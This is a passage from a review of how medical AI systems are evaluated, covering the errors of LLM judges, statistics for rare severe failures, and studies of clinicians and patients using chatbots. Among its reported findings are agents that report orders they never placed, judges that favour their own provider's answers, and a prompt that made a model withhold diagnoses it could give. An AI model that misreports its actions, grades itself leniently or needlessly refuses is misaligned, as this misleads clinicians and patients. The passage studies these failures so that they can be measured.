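| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 99% |
| Order contradicts the blood test | 60 | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| Required blood test skipped | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 100% | 70% | 49% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
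| **All errors** | **416** | **91%** | **71%** | **84%** |

The benchmark's grader passed all 38 runs that skipped a required blood test, because the final orders were correct. The judges did worst on misreported values, though they sometimes detected the error and still gave a verdict of "safe". Ghafouri read 40 explanations for that verdict, and nine of them included a statement that the reported value contradicted the record.

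MedGemma, which is trained on medical data, was a worse judge than Gemma 3, its general-purpose counterpart, with a discrimination of 0.73 against 0.81. It also accepted four of nine answers with tenfold overdoses, while no other judge accepted any. Combining all six judges raised discrimination only to about 0.85, because they tended to miss the same errors.

Flagging a run if either the step checker or a majority of the judges rejected it caught 97% of the planted errors. This result probably makes the combination look better than it is. Every correct run had to pass the checker to enter the study, so the checker could not raise a false alarm, and the same researcher designed both the checker and the errors. The mix of planted errors also differs from what agents produce on their own. The checker flagged nine of 587 ordinary runs that the benchmark's grader had accepted. When errors are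 that rare, most alarms are false. If 1% of runs were faulty, only about a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct.

The tasks were short, no clinician reviewed the severity levels, and the judges were open-weight models with at most 120 billion parameters. A leading commercial model of late 2026 would probably compare numbers more reliably, but it still couldn't check a number against a record that the evaluator hadn't given it.

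### Judges that are more lenient than clinicians

When a language model judges a trajectory, much of its work is comparing one entry with another. The choice of judge matters more when grading whether an answer is cautious enough, because that is a matter of opinion. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations. Four models answered the shortened versions, and the same four models then graded all 200 answers. An answer passed if it acknowledged that information was missing, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question.

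Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is a physician, graded 50 of the answers without knowing which model had written them. The four LLM judges passed between 66% (Grok 4.3) and 84% (GPT-5.5) of these answers. The stricter independent clinician passed 52%, significantly fewer than any of the judges, and rejected about a quarter of the 31 answers that all four judges passed.

However, the other independent clinician passed 70%, and only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than that clinician. The kappa between the two clinicians was just 0.47. Afrasyab suggests that they may hold different but defensible views, one preferring to clarify before advising and the other accepting conditional advice. If so, the evaluator has to choose a standard before anyone can call a judge too lenient.

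The deletions also produced some flawed prompts. An audit of the 33 prompts behind the 50 answers found 14 that a model could still answer properly and seven that asked for rewriting or administrative help. One shortened message broke off partway through a question about whether using a single line of cocaine was safe. Gemini 3.5 Flash pointed out that the question was incomplete, guessed the rest and firmly advised against using cocaine. The judge failed that answer, though many clinicians would accept it. On the prompts that did lack needed clinical information, the gap between the judges and the human majority grew from 21 to 29 percentage points, so the flawed prompts don't explain the judges' leniency.

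### Judges that grade their own answers

The same study tested whether judges favour their own provider's model. GPT-5.5 passed 86% of its own answers, while the judges from Anthropic, xAI and Google passed 78%, 67% and 64% of them. GPT-5.5 ranked second of the four models when it was the only judge, with 14% of its answers judged overconfident, and third when only the other three judges were used, with 30% judged overconfident.

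Part of this gap is general leniency, because GPT-5.5 also graded the other models generously. After subtracting that, Afrasyab estimates that GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers by about 11 points, which could be due to chance. Across all four judges, the tendency to favour their own model was statistically significant (p = 0.04). The test compared the real pairing of judges and models with all 24 possible pairings, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/24, or about 0.04. With so few pairings, even the lowest possible p-value isn't very strong evidence.

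Philipp and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger set of answers. Four of five judges rated their own answers 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points more favourably than judges from other model families rated them. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, was harsher on its own answers than the other judges were. The comparison doesn't correct for how lenient each judge is in general, so the judges' true preference for their own answers may be smaller.

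A judge from the same model family as the system can miss errors even if it doesn't favour the system's answers. Li and colleagues point out that the two models learned from similar data and are likely to have the same gaps in their knowledge. If neither has learned that two drugs interact, the system will recommend them together and the judge will pass the answer. A judge from another provider is less likely to share the gap, but the overlapping errors in the fault-injection study suggest that changing the judge doesn't remove the problem.

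### A judge that was too strict

Judges can also err in the other direction. A second study, Afrasyab's *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), tested a prompt that tells a model to list the evidence it has and lacks before it answers. The main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, labelled 49.3% of the answers unsafe with an ordinary prompt and 24.7% with the new one, a drop of 24.7 points before rounding. When Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same answers, the drop was only 13.1 points.

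When the two judges disagreed, GPT-5.4-nano was almost always the stricter one. It rated 1,147 answers unsafe that Sonnet rated safe, and the reverse happened 15 times. Two clinicians reviewed a sample of the 1,147 and agreed with Sonnet's rating on all 46 that they could assess.

In a separate sample with more unsafe answers, GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six answers that at least two of three clinicians considered unsafe, but also 45% of the safe ones. It might work as a first filter, with clinicians reading whatever it flags, but it flags too many safe answers to support a public claim that half of a model's answers are unsafe. The new prompt also worsened the performance of some models. According to another LLM judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate of correct diagnoses on complete cases fell from 75% to 17%, because it began to withhold a diagnosis even when it had enough information.

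### Suicide risk, and risks that judges see differently

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) validated the judge in VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. Language models played users at different levels of risk in 90 conversations with three general chatbots. Three clinicians then rated each conversation on five points, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts and whether it guided the user to human help. The possible ratings for each point were best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm, and not relevant.

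The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works with more than two raters. Alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians, and 0.77 to 0.82 between each of four LLM judges and the clinicians' consensus. The clinicians' figure is not directly comparable with the judges' figures, for the reason the German study illustrates. When the researchers added one judge, GPT-4o, to the clinicians as another rater, alpha was 0.76, about the same as for the clinicians alone.

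The clinicians' consensus was high potential for harm in 106 ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified 82 of them (77%), the lowest sensitivity of the four judges, and GPT-5.2 identified 90 (85%), the highest. But Sonnet had the highest alpha, 0.82, compared with 0.78 for GPT-5.2. A developer who chose the judge by alpha would therefore have chosen the one that missed the most high-harm ratings, though the difference of eight ratings between Sonnet and GPT-5.2 could be due to chance.

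Averages also hid a type of error that GPT-4o rarely flagged. GPT-4o was stricter than the clinicians in 25 ratings and more lenient in another 25, so overall it looked balanced. But the clinicians marked a chatbot down for giving the user a psychiatric diagnosis in 10% of their ratings, while GPT-4o did so in about 1%. A developer who relied on GPT-4o's ratings would rarely learn that a chatbot was diagnosing its users.

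Some of the judges' apparent misses may be mistakes in the clinicians' reference ratings. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was the widest possible, with one choosing "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". All six clinicians worked for the same company, Spring Health, and trained together on the rubric. Clinicians from elsewhere might agree less.

Agreement also varies with the type of risk. Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, had three LLM judges rate the severity of six kinds of risky language in answers to 200 patients' questions. Alpha among the judges was 0.71 for doses and 0.66 for advice on how urgently to seek care, but only 0.31 for overconfident claims and 0.19 for high-alert medicines, drugs such as insulin that are especially dangerous when misused. Doshi attributes the difference to the first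 two being recognisable from the words used, while the last two require clinical judgment. These figures measure only whether the judges agree with each other. Low agreement means that some of their ratings must be wrong, but the judges could also agree on a wrong rating.

### Why NOHARM's grader does better

The worst result for LLM judges is on omissions, which account for most of the severe harm in NOHARM. Ghafouri cites a 2026 study by Fox and colleagues in which LLM judges of AI-written clinical notes detected added or altered content but did little better than chance at detecting omissions.

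NOHARM relies on an LLM judge to detect omissions, so this would be a serious problem if its judge worked the same way. In NOHARM, Gemini 3 Flash lists the actions in an answer and matches them with the actions that experts rated, then Gemini 3.5 Flash reviews the matches and corrects mistakes. Wu and colleagues compared the results with 1,410 labels from three physicians, using a weighted kappa that penalises small disagreements less than large ones. Kappa was 0.80 between the judge and the physicians and 0.78 between the physicians themselves. Both figures are averages over individual physicians, so the comparison is fair. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer, kappa was 0.82.

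The most likely explanation is that this judge has an easier task. In the earlier example of the woman who may go blind without steroids, physicians have already recorded that leaving them out is dangerous, so the judge only has to check whether the plan includes them.

The fault-injection study fits this explanation. Its judges caught 95% of the skipped blood tests, although a skipped test is an omission. The MedAgentBench task usually specifies what the agent must check first, so the judge could compare the trajectory with a written requirement. Judges of clinical notes may have no such requirement. The review by Li and colleagues also fits, since agreement with experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation and from 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. The rubric experiment by Farrow and colleagues is consistent with this too, because far more damaged answers tied with the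 originals after the criteria that checked medical facts were removed.

Even with an expert key, a language model can grade unreliably. HealthBench's judge also works from physicians' criteria, but its agreement with physicians was only 0.57 to 0.71 by average F1 score. Physicians agreed with each other about as poorly. A criterion may still call for judgment, for instance about whether a reply expresses the right amount of doubt. In the fault-injection study, the judges were given the record and still passed half of the misreported values, partly because they hadn't been instructed to count contradictions of the record as unsafe.

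No study here had the same judge grade the same answers with and without an expert key, so the explanation remains an inference. That experiment would be easy to run on NOHARM's public cases. NOHARM's severe-harm rate also depends on how often the grader credits an answer with a severe action it left out, which a kappa of 0.80 over all actions doesn't show.

### Testing a judge before relying on it

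Planted errors are the best place to start when testing a judge. Evaluators can take answers that physicians have approved, put one dangerous error in a copy of each, and have the judge grade both versions. Some of the errors should be deletions of a critical recommendation, since omissions seem to be the hardest errors for judges to detect. A few harmless edits are also useful for making sure that the judge isn't reacting to every change. For this purpose, Ghafouri rearranged the fields in a medical order or added a trailing zero to a number. Evaluators should report sensitivity for each type of error, and separately for severe errors, always with the false-alarm rate.

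Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so physicians also need to grade real answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. A random sample may contain hardly any unsafe answers. Afrasyab therefore chose 72 answers from situations likely to produce mistakes, such as cases with missing information and prompts that forced the model to commit to an answer. It chose them without using the judge's labels. Including only answers the judge had flagged would have guaranteed that the judge's measured sensitivity was 100%. Even this sample had only six answers that most of the clinicians considered unsafe, so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 61% to 100%.

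The physicians' labels also need checking. One of Afrasyab's three reviewers labelled 6% of one set of answers unsafe, then 88% of another, and gave nearly identical reasons for 79 of 90 answers. Afrasyab excluded that reviewer's verdicts on the second set.

At least one judge should come from a different provider than the system under test. If two systems swap ranks when the judge changes, the evaluator should report both rankings. Adding more judges doesn't necessarily bring the verdict closer to that of clinicians. In the missing-information study, passing an answer when at least two of the four judges approved it gave a kappa of 0.30 with the stricter clinician, while requiring all four gave 0.56. The sample was too small to establish which rule is better, but requiring unanimous approval is a sensible default when a missed danger is worse than a false alarm.

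When a question has a definite answer, an ordinary program should check it. A program can confirm that the order is for the right patient, that the required blood test came first, and that an order the agent reported actually exists. It applies the same rule every time, and its developers can inspect its mistakes. But a program finds only the errors somebody thought to write a rule for, as the step checker's 0% on wrong codes shows.

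Clinicians can then read the answers on which the judges and programs disagree. That uses their time well, but it can't reveal errors that every automated method missed, so they should also read a random sample of the answers that all the methods passed. Model judges rarely decline to grade an answer. In the German study, physicians declined more often as questions got harder, for about 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini gave a definite verdict on all 19,000 answers.

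GPT-4o's ratings in VERA-MH were almost identical over five runs, with an alpha of 0.98. Such agreement is only weak evidence that a judge's ratings are correct, because a model that overlooks diagnoses in one run will probably overlook them in the others.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If evaluators know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate the true rate of unsafe answers from the rate it flags:

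true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 10% of a system's answers as unsafe, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate of unsafe answers is then (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or about 6.7%. In 1,000 answers, about 67 are unsafe, and the judge catches about 53 of them and misses about 13. It also flags about 47 of the 933 safe answers, so nearly half of its 100 flags are false alarms.

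When unsafe answers are rare, a small error in the estimated specificity can change the corrected rate a lot. If the evaluators estimated the specificity of 0.95 from 200 safe answers, 10 of which the judge wrongly flagged, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.91 to 0.97. Across that interval, the corrected rate ranges from 1.4% to 9.4%, even if the sensitivity is known exactly. Physicians who validate a judge therefore need to read many safe answers as well as look for unsafe ones.

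The judge's sensitivity and specificity also have to be the same in the validation sample as in the answers being corrected. The overstrict judge, GPT-5.4-nano, had a sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.55 in the validation sample. It flagged 49.3% of answers under the ordinary prompt, which corrects to 7.8%. That is plausible, since clinicians called 6.7% of the answers in another sample unsafe. Under the cautious prompt, it flagged 24.7%, which corrects to −37%. A negative rate is impossible, so the judge must have raised fewer false alarms on the cautiously worded answers than on the validation sample.

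The judge's false-alarm rate probably also differs between the systems it grades. GPT-5.4-nano judged Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers unsafe 54 percentage points more often than Sonnet did, but the gap was only about five points for Grok 4.3. A single correction for both systems would leave Gemini looking much more dangerous than it is. Evaluators comparing two systems should validate the judge separately on each system's answers, and again whenever they change the judge, its prompt or the systems' prompt.

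## Estimating how often severe failures occur

Even if every answer is graded correctly, the measured failure rate describes only the cases in the test. To make a claim about new cases, evaluators have to estimate how far the true failure rate could differ from the measured one. That depends mostly on the number of independent cases, which is often far smaller than the number of answers.

### No failures in 100 cases

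Suppose a system answers 100 randomly chosen cases without a severe failure. If its true failure rate were 3%, it would still do this about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). The result therefore rules out rates above about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not lower rates. In general, the highest rate p that n cases without a severe failure do not rule out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

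| Clean independent cases | Highest failure rate still plausible | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews public safety tests for language models. The largest of these has 2,100 prompts, which is too few to rule out harmful replies to 1 in 1,000 prompts.

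Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that no trial participant had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for them, advises asking how thorough the search for harm was. For AI, that means checking what the grader misses. If an LLM judge catches only 40% of unsafe answers and flags none in 100 cases, the true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as 7.5%.

In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) had an open model review the medication of 277 patients. A clinician found a problem in 206 of them, all of whom the model had flagged. The rule of three would put the model's miss rate below about 1.5%. But in repeated runs, the model failed to flag 3.6% of the patients it had flagged the first time, which suggests a typical run would miss about seven of the 206. The clinician saw the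 model's output while judging each patient, which Normand and colleagues think probably inflated the agreement. The model and the clinician may also have missed some of the same problems.

The failure must also be possible in the cases tested. Only about 37 of NOHARM's 100 cases contain an action that would be severely harmful to omit. A system that omitted none of those actions could still have a true omission rate of about 8% in such cases. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tests a method for certifying that a clinical AI stays within a harm limit. Certifying a 1% limit at 95% confidence takes at least 299 severe cases with no errors, and more if the developer has picked the best of many candidates. None of the paper's three test settings had enough severe cases to reach that higher number.

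### Many answers from few cases

NOHARM contains 1,100 items, but these are 100 cases in 11 versions each. A model that misses a diagnosis in one version will probably miss it in the others. The within-case correlation measures this tendency. It is 0 if the versions fail independently and 1 if they always pass or fail together. With m versions per case and a correlation of ρ:

effective number of cases = number of items / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

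In NOHARM the correlation is between 0.5 and 0.85, so the 1,100 items carry as much information as 183 to 116 independent cases. If a system had no severe failures, the upper limit on its severe failure rate would be roughly 1.6% to 2.6%, not the 0.3% (3/1,100) obtained by treating the items as independent. Writing more versions would hardly help, because at a correlation of 0.5 even an unlimited number would carry only as much information as 200 independent cases.

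Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the uncertainty in a measured failure rate into differences between tasks and randomness between runs. Running each case more times reduces only the second. For example, two systems might each fail 10% of the time in a test of 100 cases, one because it has a 10% chance of failing on any case and the other because it always fails on the same ten. With one run per case, both rates have a standard error of 3 percentage points. Ten runs per case cut it to about 1 point for the first system but leave it at 3 for the second, because the remaining uncertainty is about how common the cases it always fails are outside the test.

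A cluster bootstrap produces a confidence interval that takes this into account. Wu and colleagues use one for NOHARM, and it works like this:

1. Keep all the answers to a case together, including every version and every run.
2. Draw ten cases at random from each specialty's ten, putting each case back after drawing it. Some cases will appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Calculate the severe-harm rate for this new set of 100.
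4. Repeat the draw several thousand times.
5. Sort the rates and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% confidence interval.

The method doesn't give a useful interval when the original set has no failures, because every new set also has none and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The rule of three, applied to the number of cases, works better then.

Comparing two systems on the same cases takes fewer cases than estimating either system's rate precisely. *PatientFlowSynth* (2026) compared an agent's success under two conditions, using the same 225 patients in both and 16 episodes per patient in each. The success rates differed by 10.6 points, with an interval of 8.4 to 12.8. This interval is about as narrow as it would be if all 7,200 episodes were independent, because a difficult patient lowers both success rates and so has little effect on the difference.

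Evaluators can waste this advantage. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) compared four chatbots on the same 222 questions and found problems in 21.6% to 43.2% of their answers, depending on the chatbot. Only two of the six pairwise differences were statistically significant, but the tests treated the chatbots as if they had answered different questions. A test that compared the chatbots' answers question by question might have detected more differences.

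### Repeated attempts

If a system has a 2% chance of a severe failure each time it answers, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in ten attempts at the same question is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If it instead fails every time on 2% of questions and never on the rest, the chance of a failure on a randomly chosen question stays at 2% however many times the system answers it. Real systems fall between these two cases, and SaFE-Scale's results suggest that many dangerous errors recur on the same questions.

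Benchmarks for agents report both pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. Pass^k is the relevant measure for safety, because a patient gets one attempt and can't choose the best of several.

In *EHR-Complex* (2026), a test of agents on health records, strong models solved about 62% of 783 tasks in one run but fewer than 53% in all four runs. If the models had the same 62% chance of solving every task, they would solve only 15% four times in a row, so successes and failures are concentrated in particular tasks. The drop occurred even though the researchers had set the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, to zero.

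Pass^k scores also depend on the formula used. For PhysicianBench, Liu and colleagues cube the share of runs that succeeded, so a task with two successes in three runs earns (2/3)³, or about 30% of full credit. If they applied the formula as written, the best agent, which scored 46% for one attempt and 28% for three, completed only about 14% to 26% of the tasks all three times. *CHI-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on healthcare workflows, gives credit only when all three runs succeed.

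Success rates understate how much free-text answers vary. Normand and colleagues ran their system ten times per patient and had a judge score each output from 0 to 1. The gap between a patient's best and worst scores averaged 0.55, and the score was nearly constant for only 14% of patients. Little of this variation came from the judge, whose scores varied about a fifth as much when it scored the same output repeatedly.

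Newer models also vary between runs. In *ClinSeekAgent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol answered questions about patient records in five runs. It gave the same answer every time on 30% to 75% of the questions, depending on the benchmark and how the model received the record. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests whether models support clinical claims with exact quotations. GPT-5.4-mini scored 60.3, 68.8 and 66.7 in three identical rounds, so it could rank above or below a model that scored 65, depending on which round was used.

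*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (Berger, Khanna and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance on HealthBench falls by about a third when only the worst of several replies is counted. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI saw major improvements in its newer models but acknowledged that work remained.

A worst-of-several score can't be interpreted without the number of attempts, because it falls as attempts are added even if the system stays the same. Grading errors also accumulate with more attempts. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of safe answers, independently each time, it would fail about 40% of cases at least once in ten attempts even if every answer were safe.

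Consistent answers are not necessarily safe. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) found that Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option under all five styles of prompt on 77 of 200 exam questions. Evaluators should therefore report both the share of cases with a severe failure in at least one run and the share with a severe failure in every run.

### Rates per case, per action and per specialty

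The same graded answers can produce very different failure rates, depending on whether errors are counted per case or per recommended action. Suppose a system recommends ten actions in each of 100 cases and makes nine severe errors of commission, all in different cases. Its failure rate is 9% of cases but 0.9% of recommended actions. Adding ten harmless recommendations to every answer would halve the second figure without making any patient safer. A rate per recommended action also does not naturally include omissions, so the rate per case is the better main figure to report.

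The first version of NOHARM also reported a "number needed to harm", the average number of cases for every one with potential for severe harm. It is calculated as 1 divided by the severe-harm rate. In clinical trials, researchers first subtract the comparison group's rate from the treatment group's, so the number reflects only the extra harm that the treatment causes. The table applies both calculations to the 2026 severe-harm rates.

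| Answer | Cases with potential for severe harm | Cases per severe failure | Cases per severe failure avoided, compared with no recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMBOSS LiSA | 2.9% | 34 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% | 11 | 3.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.5% | 4 | 8.0 |
| No recommendations | 37% | 2.7 | – |

Evaluators could report GPT-5.5's results as "one severe failure in 11 cases", which sounds alarming, or as "one severe failure avoided in every 3.6 cases", which sounds like a success. They should probably just give the percentage, to avoid confusion with the clinical-trial term.

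Counting errors instead of cases can change whether a model appears better or worse than no advice. In that first version, the two worst models made about 40 severe errors in 100 cases, while doing nothing produced 29, so they looked worse than no advice. But their errors were concentrated in at most 22% of cases, while doing nothing had potential for severe harm in about 29%. Counted by cases, every model was better than no advice.

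With few cases per specialty, it is hard to tell whether a system is much more dangerous in one specialty than its overall rate suggests. NOHARM has ten cases per specialty, so a system with no severe failures in cardiology could still have a true rate of up to 26% there. Picking out the worst specialty afterwards can also make the system look worse there than it is. If the true rate were 10% in all ten specialties, there would be a 52% chance of seeing three or more failures in at least one of them. A bad result in one specialty is therefore only weak evidence that the system is worse there, though it is a good reason to test more cases from that specialty.

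It helps to choose the subgroups in advance and look for a trend. Normand and colleagues found that the average score fell from 0.83 for patients on at most four medicines to 0.65 for those on 15 or more. In their sample, 74% of patients had problems, compared with an estimated 41.5% in the wider population. They therefore reweighted a random subset of the sample, which raised the estimated specificity from 83% to 92%.

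### Compared with what?

Whether a failure rate is acceptable depends on what would happen without the system. GPT-5.5's failure rate of 8.9% is 76% lower than the rate for doing nothing, but three times LiSA's.

Doing nothing is a reasonable comparator if patients would otherwise get no advice. For a tool that physicians consult, the comparator should be physicians working without it. In the first version of their paper, Wu and colleagues had ten internists answer 30 of the cases without AI. On a severity-weighted safety score, the best model scored 9.7 points higher than the internists, and the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower. The internists were generalists, so the result doesn't apply to a clinic where a specialist would answer.

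A hospital updating its software should compare the new version with the old one. OpenAI published error rates for high-stakes situations, based on part of HealthBench Consensus: 0.4% for GPT-5 with reasoning, 3.4% for o3 and 20.6% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 with reasoning made 88% fewer errors than o3 and 98% fewer than GPT-4o. Neither comparison shows that 0.4% is low enough, because a system that improves on a poor one may still perform worse than a competent physician.

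Developers have an incentive to pick the most flattering comparator after seeing the results, so evaluators should name it beforehand.

### Weights and prompts that change the order

Composite scores depend on how heavily they penalize each kind of error. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) gives a model 1 point for a correct answer to a patient's question, half a point for a partly correct one and nothing for a wrong one. Claude Haiku scored 54.4% and GPT-4o 53.4%, but Haiku got 19.2% of answers wrong, compared with 11.7% for GPT-4o. Deducting 0.14 points for each wrong answer would put GPT-4o ahead.

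The gap was larger in *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health. GPT-5.4 ranked third by average score and Grok 3 ranked seventh, but 47.5% of GPT-5.4's responses contained an unsafe recommendation or an unsafe omission, compared with 33.3% of Grok 3's.

Penalties for length can have a similar effect. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report*, NAVER's model scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on HealthBench Hard before the researchers adjusted for length, and lower than both after. The NAVER model's answers averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

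Prompts affect safety scores because they change how much a system recommends. Wu and colleagues tested one prompt that asked for at most five recommendations unless more were necessary, and another that asked the model to maximise benefit and minimise harm. Switching to the second, less restrictive prompt made GPT-5 safer and Gemini 2.5 Flash less safe. A change of prompt could easily reverse the ranking of two systems with similar scores.

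Llama 4 Maverick had one of the five lowest severe-harm rates in the 2025 version of NOHARM and the highest of the general models in the 2026 version. Newer competitors explain part of its fall in rank, but its rate also rose, from around one case in 11 to one in four. Wu and colleagues had changed both the prompts and the scoring between versions. The severe-harm rate for doing nothing also rose, from about 29% to 37%, which suggests that the scoring became stricter. Failure rates from different versions of a benchmark should therefore never be compared as if they measured the same thing.

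### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a claim about severe failures:

- how the evaluators chose the cases, how many were independent, and in how many a severe failure was possible
- the exact version of the system, its prompt and tools, the test dates and the number of runs per case
- the number of cases with a severe failure, with a confidence interval based on cases, or the upper limit if there were none
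- separate counts for omissions and commissions
- how many cases had a severe failure in at least one run, and how many in every run
- results for specialties and patient groups chosen in advance, with the number of cases in each
- the comparator's result on the same cases, and the difference with its interval
- who or what graded the answers, how many dangerous answers the grader misses, and whether the rate corrects for this
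- the weights behind any composite score, and whether other reasonable weights, prompts or graders would change the order of the systems

The wording of the claim matters as much as the numbers, because a rate of potential harm is not a rate of injuries. For a hypothetical system, a correctly worded claim would be:

In a random sample of 400 questions that physicians at one clinic sent to specialists in 2026, three specialists unanimously judged that version 3.1's first answer could cause severe harm for 12 questions (3.0%; 95% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.2%). Ten of the 12 errors were omissions. Over five runs, 22 questions (5.5%) received at least one such answer. The previous version's first answer could cause severe harm for 26 of the same 400 questions (6.5%), a difference of 3.5 percentage points (1.0 to 6.0). These figures describe what could happen if a clinician followed the advice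 as written, since no patient received it.

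## Testing with clinicians and patients and monitoring in use

Testing a model alone means giving it a written case and grading its reply. This can't show what real users would type, which parts of the reply they would believe, or what they would do next. A physician may catch the model's mistake or ignore its best suggestion, and a patient may leave out the most important symptom. Either user can make the outcome much better or worse than one would expect from the model's score.

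### A disputed failure rate for ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public about symptoms, on 7 January 2026. Seven weeks later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers ran each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct levels using guidelines.

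The 52% is 33 of 64 responses, all from four cases about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. In another 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health never under-triaged. The results therefore show a serious fault with one kind of asthma attack, but they don't measure how often the product misses emergencies in general.

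In one case, a 27-year-old man wrote that he had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 versions of the case without test results, but in none of the 16 that included normal test results.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that much of the 52% comes from the test's format. They couldn't access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they gave the same 60 cases to six other models. The table shows the results for the four emergency cases.

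| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | One of four letters | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 50% |

In every free-text failure, the model advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the graders counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". In 60% of the free-text answers, the urgency depended on something the model asked the patient to check or report, which a test with only one message can't follow up. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, free text had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro never picked the letter for emergency care in 25 multiple-choice attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers.

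These results don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test it. Seeing a doctor the same day, as advised, can also be too late for someone struggling to breathe. The harm from that advice would depend on what the person does after reading it, and neither study included users.

### Physicians with an AI assistant

Wu and colleagues tested how much an AI assistant helps physicians with NOHARM's consultation cases. They gave six cases to each of 101 American physicians, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each physician wrote plans for two cases with web searches and reference works but no AI, two with GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and two with any resource they liked. The order varied between physicians so that practice or fatigue would not favour one condition. The researchers scored the resulting 606 plans, 202 per condition, in the same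 way as the models' answers.

Physicians scored significantly higher in both arms that allowed AI than in the arm without it. The gains were modest, though, and assisted physicians still scored below the leading models alone.

One reason is that many physicians barely used the assistant. Only 72 of the 101 sent it a message, and they averaged 1.8 messages per case. The transcripts also show that GPT-5.4 often suggested an appropriate action that the physician then left out of the plan. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added all of its suggestions to their plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4. The physicians must therefore also have thought of useful actions that the assistant missed.

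Physicians who used AI scored much higher than those who didn't, but the physicians chose whether to use it. Those who did may already have been more thorough, or had easier cases, so the randomised comparison is the better estimate of the benefit. Part of the gap between physicians and models may also come from NOHARM's strict grading, if physicians left out routine advice because they were only answering for a study.

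### Members of the public with a chatbot

Most patients lack the experience that lets a physician judge a chatbot's suggestions. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was often a web search. Participants imagined being in one or two of ten medical scenarios, named conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose what to do on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

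| Where the researchers looked for a relevant condition | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The model's answer when it received the whole scenario | 95% |
| Anywhere in the conversation between model and participant | about 69% |
| The participant's final answer | less than 35% |

The first drop happened mostly because participants didn't tell the model everything. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. The second drop, from 69% to 35%, is larger. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. 39% of the conditions that participants listed at the end were correct, so participants did little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

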